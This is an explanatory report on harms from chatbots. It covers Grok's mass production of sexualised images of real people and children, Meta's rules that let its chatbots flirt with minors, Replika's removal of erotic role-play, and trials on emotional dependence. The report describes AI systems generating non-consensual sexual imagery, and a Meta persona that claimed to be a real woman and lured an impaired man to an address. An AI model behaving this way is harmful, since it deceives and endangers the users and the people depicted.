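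The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. The estimate depends far more on the definition of a sexualized image, which includes swimwear and would have covered Musk's own bikini picture. The centre also did not look at the requests behind the images, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. It therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist, so the 3 million is not a count of victims.

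The estimate for children is less certain. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of the Paris non-profit AI Forensics found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Most of that sample predates the surge, and he counted only the apparently under-age images that a manual check confirmed. Even at his rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images.

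All three studies covered only what Grok posted publicly. Users of the app and website could make images in private, and nobody outside the company has a reliable count of those.

### What the restrictions changed

In early January, Grok's account posted that "lapses in safeguards" had occurred and that urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post is weak evidence of what xAI knew, since a chatbot can produce an apology on request. The company itself first acted on 8 January, when X limited image generation through the account to paying users. The number of images then fell sharply. In mid-January, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes the commitment as covering jurisdictions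 where such images are illegal.

These rules applied to X, but when the Times published its figures on 22 January, Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. By March xAI had restricted the image generator there to subscribers, which may have discouraged casual users but gave no protection against those who paid.

The best evidence on the restrictions is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology. The researchers collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, well after the new rules, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3 per cent of the 50,041. The confirmed cases appeared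 throughout the period.

This 3 per cent is not directly comparable with January's 41 to 65 per cent, because the Delft team counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, a much narrower category than pictures of people in swimwear. The team also had no data of its own from before the restrictions and therefore declined to estimate a trend. Still, the drop in volume and the Times's observation that Grok largely ignored bikini requests after the change both suggest a real improvement. The 3 per cent may also be slightly low. The team's accuracy check on 200 conversations suggests that the model missed about one case among the 100 it had not flagged. At that rate the full set would contain several hundred more cases, although one missed case is too few for a reliable estimate.

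Their results also suggest that X could have stopped most of the abuse by running a similar classifier before posting each image, if it accepted a similar rate of false flags. The model wrongly flagged 1,117 harmless conversations, about 2.3 per cent of all the harmless ones. X could also have acted against accounts. The nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters for more than half.

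In June, after the study ended, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform.

### Why the user's consent does not help

The usual safeguards for adult content are age checks, warnings and opt-in settings. Someone who asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photo can comply with all three. The colleague may never have opened the app, and may learn of the image only when someone sends it to them.

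Fontana and colleagues could not verify consent, so they looked at how users described the person in the picture. Users claimed to be that person in only 57 of the 1,526 cases and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. This measure is imperfect, because a user may lie or have a friend's permission. But if X had refused every sexualised edit of a real person, it would have blocked about 26 images of somebody else for each one that a user requested of themselves. A filter that strict would refuse some legitimate requests, but the harm from those refusals is small compared with the harm it prevents.

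Asking users about consent would not be enough either. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok kept producing sexualised images even after users said the person did not consent.

The victims were mostly women, and many were not famous. About 81 per cent of the people targeted in the Delft data presented as feminine. The model classed 23 per cent of targets as private individuals, but it judged public status correctly only about half the time. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in 6 per cent of all Grok's images, which also suggests that much of the rest showed ordinary users.

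Grok's place on X made the harm worse. Making a sexual deepfake used to mean finding a tool, supplying a photograph, generating the image and then publishing it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues observe that Grok combined these into a single public act. It often took place in front of the victim. In 97.5 per cent of the replies that mentioned Grok, Bouchaud found, the user was writing under another person's post. (That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests.)

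Removing an image afterwards undoes only part of the harm. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 per cent were still accessible on X on 15 January, and others remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts had gone. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. Fontana and colleagues also cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found that its effects included isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress.

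### Regulators and courts

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines did the same within a week. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, after X and xAI announced or promised new safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February. The blocks put pressure on the company within days, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes. Japan asked X for improvements under an AI law that carries no penalties.

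In the United Kingdom, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but its powers cover only part of the problem. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. It therefore covers Grok's posts on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally does not cover an image someone makes alone in the standalone app unless the image is pornographic. Even then, the duty is to keep children from seeing it, which does not protect the person depicted. Since 6 February it has also been an offence in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but that law is aimed at the user.

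The investigation remains open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that some age-gated pornography on X had been accessible to unverified accounts and that X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection duties to focus on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional finding, but planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, the UK's data regulator opened a separate investigation into how X and xAI used people's personal data.

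The European Union's main case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done so before deploying Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official said the Commission was not convinced by the measures X had taken up to then, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

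As of 3 December, the Commission had announced no outcome. It fined X 120 million euros in late 2025, but that was for its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging that fine with the US government's support. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. That objection is fair in X's case, but a ban on the tools may also reach standalone apps that the platform rules do not cover.

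National authorities in Europe have their own cases. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider investigation, and continued it after Musk failed to attend a hearing in April. Ireland's data regulator opened an inquiry, and by March Irish police had 244 investigations under way into images from Grok. Canada's privacy commissioner went further than most authorities, concluding in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

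In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the images. Several plaintiffs have sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok produced sexualised images of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that a Grok user turned their pictures into child abuse material, and the city of Baltimore alleges violations of consumer protection law. California's investigation and these lawsuits were still pending in June.

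A British case may settle more directly what a company owes to someone who isn't its customer. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in June over sexualised images of her. Her claim relies on data protection law and misuse of private information, according to InternetUA's *Порушення закону. Британська депутатка подала до суду на xAI через відверті зображення* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Neither ground requires her to have used Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she asked the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards. X has maintained that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and Asato's case tests whether the company is also liable.

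### How far this applies to text

OpenAI's plan for text-only erotica would have avoided most of this harm, but a story can also be about a real person. In July 2025 users got Grok's public account to post violent sexual fantasies about a Minnesota political commentator, without any image. Readers are less likely to mistake a story than a picture for a record of real events, and a story spreads less easily because people have to read it. It can still humiliate or threaten the person, particularly if it mentions where they work or live. It also matters a lot whether the chatbot publishes the story itself. ChatGPT answers in a private window, so a user who wants to harass someone has to copy the story and post it elsewhere.

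Text is harder to filter than images in one respect. An uploaded photograph is a strong sign that a real person is involved, whereas a first name in a story could belong to a classmate or an invented character. A chatbot can learn to refuse erotica about film stars, but refusing it about every character with an ordinary first name would block most erotic fiction. Private individuals would therefore get less protection than celebrities, unless the user reveals that the character is somebody they know.

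People also disagree about whether a sexual story that nobody else reads wrongs the person it describes. Fontana and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans strongly opposed making sexual images of people without their consent, as well as sharing them. The survey did not cover text, and people have always been free to write private fantasies for themselves. A company that allows erotica could still reasonably refuse to write sexual stories about identifiable people, since the user loses little and the person described has no chance to object.

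## Meta's rules on romantic chat with children

Romantic or sexual text can harm its reader, particularly a child, even when it describes no real person. Meta offers a general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as well as AI characters, which are companion chatbots with invented personalities. Users can be as young as 13, and until August 2025 Meta's internal rules allowed the chatbots to flirt with them.

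### What the document allowed

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) made the rules public on 14 August. They came from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Meta confirmed was authentic. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

The document permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. In one sample exchange with an eight-year-old who had taken off their shirt, the reply marked acceptable praised the child's body. In another, which All Global News' *Meta AI Rules Leak* recounts, the user mentioned still being in high school, and the reply marked acceptable described an embrace and promised everlasting love.

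The document did bar chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The second limit is odd because Meta's minimum age is 13, so it did not cover the children most likely to be using the chatbots. The document allowed Meta AI to tell a schoolchild that it loved them, but its rules on medical advice were stricter and barred the chatbot from giving an adult definitive advice in words such as "I recommend".

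According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, a section of the document dealt with users who described themselves as children. The rules allowed romantic chat even when the user's age was clear from the conversation, so better age checks would not have solved this problem.

Earlier in 2025 the Wall Street Journal had tested Meta's chatbots and reported that they would flirt and engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action issued a similar warning in April. The Reuters document partly explains these findings. Its rules for Meta's reviewers allowed chatbots to flirt with teenagers. Explicit role-play broke those rules, which points to a failure of training or enforcement. Meta needed to fix both problems, because enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have stopped the flirting.

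### Meta's explanation

After Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. All Global News, drawing on a TechCrunch report, writes that he also said somebody had put incorrect notes into the document.

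Meta may have had a sound general policy and a bad set of examples. Staff might have read a ban on "sexualised" role-play as allowing romance that stopped short of sex. A stray note is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the passages separated romantic talk from sexual acts and younger children from older ones, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. The document's revision history would show who added the examples, and whether the legal and policy staff approved them or never saw them.

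Meta's correction was also narrow. Stone told Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, that the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. One of these let the chatbot write false claims about a living person's health if it added a disclaimer. Another let it argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. Meta declined to share the new version of the rules.

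The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such rulebooks are some of the best available guides to how a chatbot will behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can criticise it without waiting for a leak. Publication would not have guaranteed a better rule, but it is hard to imagine Meta publishing the example of the eight-year-old.

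### How a company comes to write such a rule

A principle such as "do not sexualise children" is too general for someone who has to judge thousands of chatbot replies, so companies add examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz explains that Meta's staff and the contractors who moderated and trained its models consulted Meta's rules document when judging replies. The examples could be very specific. In one, the chatbot could respond to a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

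Reviewers compare new replies with the examples in the document, and the company trains the model on the reviewers' judgments, so one bad example can affect many conversations that look nothing like it.

Another difficulty is that Meta's document said "acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that they have a crush on it. Under the old rules, a reviewer could have passed a reply that kindly declined and changed the subject, but also one that played along. If the company then favoured replies that kept users talking, training would make the model more likely to play along, even though nobody had decided that this was the better answer.

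Current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the document reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, according to Common Dreams. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Internal messages that a US state later cited against Meta are more mixed. Finviz reports that, according to a February 2024 message, Zuckerberg supported blocking explicit sexual content for younger teenagers and stopping adults from creating under-age romantic characters. Other notes suggest that he favoured "choice and non-censorship" and racier conversations for adults. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused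 and called it Zuckerberg's decision. The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected the controls. Stone disputed the state's account and accused it of using evidence selectively. The employee was repeating what managers had said, so the message is better evidence of a dispute inside Meta than of Zuckerberg's exact instructions.

Reuters did not publish the reviewers' deliberations, so it is unclear why the approval process missed the problem, but each department would normally check for something different. Lawyers consider whether the company could face liability, policy staff consider whether it could defend the rule in public, and engineers consider whether a model can follow it. Romantic text without explicit sex may not be clearly illegal, and a model can easily learn to produce it, so any objection would probably have to come from the policy staff or the ethicist, who might have had to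 notice a few lines among 200 pages. A long list of approvals can make a document look safer than it is if each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked the examples.

The law is also less settled for chatbots than for social networks. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is clearly different, morally and technically, from letting a user post it, but that the law had not yet provided answers.

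### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

On the same day, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with a cognitive impairment, had died after a romantic conversation with one of Meta's chatbots. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March 2025 after three days on life support.

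He was making the journey because a chatbot had invited him to visit somebody who didn't exist, though the chatbot did not directly cause his fall and he could have fallen on another journey. The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting* reports that his daughter told Reuters "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane". Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real, but said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be.

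Wongbandue would have passed any age check. A rule that limits romantic chat to adults assumes that adults can tell they are talking to a machine, but some cannot because of dementia, a stroke or psychosis. To identify these users, a company would have to monitor everyone's conversations for signs of impairment, and it would often be wrong.

Restricting what the chatbot may say is simpler, because the company does not need to know who is vulnerable if the chatbot never insists that it is human and never invites a user to a physical address. The rule would occasionally spoil a role-play for an adult who knows it is fiction, which seems a minor drawback. Disclaimers alone offer less protection. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, the chat carried notices that the persona was not a real person, but the chatbot contradicted them in its own messages. A lonely or confused user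 has some reason to believe the affectionate message over the standard notice.

Meta's August correction removed the permission for romantic chat with children but left it in place for adults, so it did not address this problem. One death is not enough to establish how often adults are misled in this way, and Meta has the conversations that would help answer that.

### Inquiries and new limits for teenagers

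Politicians responded within days. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, wrote again to put pressure on the company, though such a letter cannot by itself force an answer. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, he criticised Meta for revising its rules only when Reuters exposed them, and cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions.

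State officials had more power. On 18 August the Texas attorney general announced an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making AI characters. *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the investigation concerned a different allegation, that the companies misled people into thinking their chatbots were mental-health tools. A week later, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. The attorneys general singled out Meta, according to *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures* (Particle.news).

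On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information on how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit children's use of them. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a specific enforcement action. They can reveal internal practices, but they do not require a company to change its product.

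Meta had by then announced its own new rules for teenagers, which *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes as a response to the criticism. In late August, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. The chatbots would also stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them, and direct them to expert resources. Teenagers would have access only to certain AI characters, chosen for education and creativity.

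In January 2026 the company went further and announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant. Suspending the characters is cruder than rewriting the rules, and it also affects teenagers who used them for harmless purposes such as practising Spanish. It spares reviewers from deciding where friendliness ends and romance begins, but it still depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers.

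### Whether the 2026 settlement covers chatbots

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a child-safety case with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied liability and put the cost at about $18 billion. The settlement's schedules add up to a maximum of $17.2 billion, and about $5 billion of that depends on whether competitors adopt similar measures, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

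The case was about social media. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists three kinds of allegation: that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, built features that encourage compulsive use, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) describes safety measures that include a two-hour daily limit, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and stronger parental controls. None of them mentions chatbots or romantic role-play.

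The agreement mentions chatbots once, in its definition of a new competitor, which excludes products whose primary function is an AI chatbot. That definition determines which other companies count when the states decide whether the industry has adopted the measures. It does not settle how the limits apply to a chatbot inside Instagram.

The exemption for messaging could matter more. Time spent messaging does not count towards the two-hour limit, and teenagers can still send messages during the night-time block. If Meta counts chatbot conversations as messaging, a teenager who has run out of time for videos could keep talking to the chatbot past midnight.

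The settlement may still help indirectly, because Meta must get better at recognising teenagers. Within a year, any commercial age-checking method it uses must mistake no more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. The targets are looser at first for systems that Meta builds itself. Meta could also use the results of these age checks to decide who gets romantic chat, but the announced measures do not require it to.

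States also appear free to bring separate cases over chatbots, since the settlement releases Meta only from claims arising from the conduct they alleged. It expressly preserves claims from certain other state investigations, which the Colorado attorney general identified in a letter not attached to the agreement. Private lawsuits can also continue. New Mexico had already won a jury verdict against Meta on its own. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the national deal did not go as far as what his state had secured (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

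On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The next large state action over chatbots came in October, when eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and that the company had misled adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

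## Emotional dependence: Replika and the controlled trials

When Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, it also ended conversations that some teenagers may have valued. The best-documented case of such a loss involves adult users of Replika, a companion chatbot.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

The American company Luka marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares". A subscription cost about $20 a month, or $300 for life, and included erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

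On 3 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The order covered only Italy, but Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

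De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used language models to classify the posts by sentiment, and a word list to find mentions of mental-health problems.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
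| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a June 2023 Replika update that added a feature, so the season and a general dislike of updates are unlikely to explain the increase. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts classed as sad and judged that 60 expressed sadness about changes to the chatbot and 40 about losing it altogether.

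The evidence on mental health is weaker. It comes from only 63 posts, which are not diagnoses, and unhappy users had more reason to post than contented ones. The study shows that many people were upset and that some described serious distress, but not how many became ill or for how long.

The same team's surveys help explain the reaction. On average, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but no closer to it than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users expected to mourn losing Replika more than losing a favourite app, car or brand, but less than losing a pet. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, so they probably overrepresent devoted users.

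Seven weeks after the removal, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version, including erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Among users who imagined that an update had made their chatbot cold and distant, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without an option to restore the old version and 39 with one. Users who imagined no change but had the same option averaged 16. Restoration seems to reduce mourning but not eliminate it, although people do not always predict their own grief well.

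In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and opened a new investigation into how it trained its model, according to the Garante's press release, *AI*, which notes a pending legal challenge. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the failings. Before February 2023 Luka had no age checks, although it said minors could not use the service, and it had identified no legal basis for processing users' data. The age checks it introduced later still had gaps. The earlier lack of age checks was one reason adults lost a feature they had paid for.

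### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI provoked a similar reaction in August 2025 when it made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. People could still discuss the same subjects, but the style of the replies changed, and thousands protested within hours. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. The same decision upset a creative professional who had built a business around the model and a user who had lost a confidant. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. This is plausible,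 but the posts came from only 381 accounts, and an association between themes in the same posts cannot show what caused the campaign.

The second withdrawal was permanent. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered adjustable warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give "plenty of notice" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). Others tried to build their own copies, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

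Two weeks' notice was better than none, but it did not prevent grief. OpenAI may still have been right to retire the model. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT that it withdrew in spring 2025 was an update to GPT-4o, and some users may have been attached to the agreeableness that made the model risky.

### How much harm a withdrawal does

The Replika and GPT-4o cases are famous because users protested, so they may exaggerate how users usually react. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 occasions on which a company altered or ended a chatbot that people used for company, and analysed Reddit discussion around 19 of them. The data covered about 7 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Three unrelated forums, including one about films, helped separate the effect of each change from that of other events online.

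When the change took effect, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 per cent on average, stress by 6 per cent and suicidal feelings by 11.5 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 2 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before the change, about 2.2 per cent would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal feelings is uncertain enough to be compatible with no increase. Stress began to subside in the following days.

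The type of change mattered more than its technical size. When a company removed something that had sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46 per cent more than when it did not. All five cases where a company narrowed what users could discuss or role-play were in this more harmful group. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, although Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people warned in advance felt less loss.

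These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change because, except where users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Their classifiers also measured the language of a forum rather than the health of its members. Still, the results agree with those from Replika, and it is fairly likely that closing a topic itself causes distress among people who have become attached, at least for some weeks.

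A company that allows erotic chat and then reverses its decision will hurt some of the users it meant to please, which is a reason for caution before allowing a topic. That harm does not justify keeping a dangerous feature. Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or legal reasons, and some of them may have prevented more harm than they caused.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

People also grieve for things that were good for them, so distress at losing a chatbot cannot show whether having one was harmful. Randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, are better suited to that question.

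The best-known trial is a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that has become hard to control or disruptive.

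The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small effect. If the three topic groups were equal in size, each had about 327 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically vary), but would probably miss a difference half as large. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also could not test whether they would have been better off without it.

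OpenAI had reported in its summary of the research that impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. The revised abstract by Fang and colleagues no longer reports this effect, so the weaker finding is safer to rely on.

OpenAI also analysed about 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, very few people used the chatbot for emotional conversations. The average user's experience may therefore be a poor guide to the experience of that small group.

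### Why heavy users can be lonelier

The trial's most quoted result is the link between heavy use and loneliness. Participants were assigned topics and voices at random but chose how long to talk. The link therefore doesn't show that heavy use made people lonely, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that the chatbot has no effect on anybody. If 30 per cent of the lonely people and 10 per cent of the others become heavy users, there will be 60 heavy users who are lonely and 80 who are not. So 43 per cent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else, even though the chatbot has made nobody lonelier.

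Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but it does not settle whether heavier use causes loneliness. Someone whose marriage ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Chatbot use may also increase loneliness, since an hour with a chatbot can replace an hour with a friend, and both effects may occur at once. In MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

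Longer studies face the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. A year is a more realistic period than four weeks, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, and almost two-thirds of the users did not return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, which works only if their model of who leaves is right.

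### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made five versions of the same chatbot with different personalities. It did this with a steering vector, a numerical adjustment inside the model that strengthens or weakens a trait. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that showed emotion, confided in the user and claimed to have lived experiences.

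They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the colder ones. The first four results are on scales of 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

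| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 (range −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer chatbots made people more attached but had no measurable effect on their health. This result is more informative than MIT's null result because its narrow ranges rule out all but very small effects of warmth on health. The warmer chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while people's sadness at parting grew.

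Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. They found it in 23 per cent of participants. They estimate that it would affect one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is an early warning sign rather than a diagnosis, based on trends in a few ratings over a month, and some people who used the cold versions showed it too.

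People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the most effusive version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that moderate level. A filter that blocked only extravagant declarations of love would therefore not block the style that people became most attached to. Companies that train models on users' immediate ratings may also favour this style, since ratings after a single conversation overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

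Talking about emotions did not help either. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped somewhat, rather than that discussing emotions did harm. This is less certain, because people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

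### Whether companionship reduces loneliness

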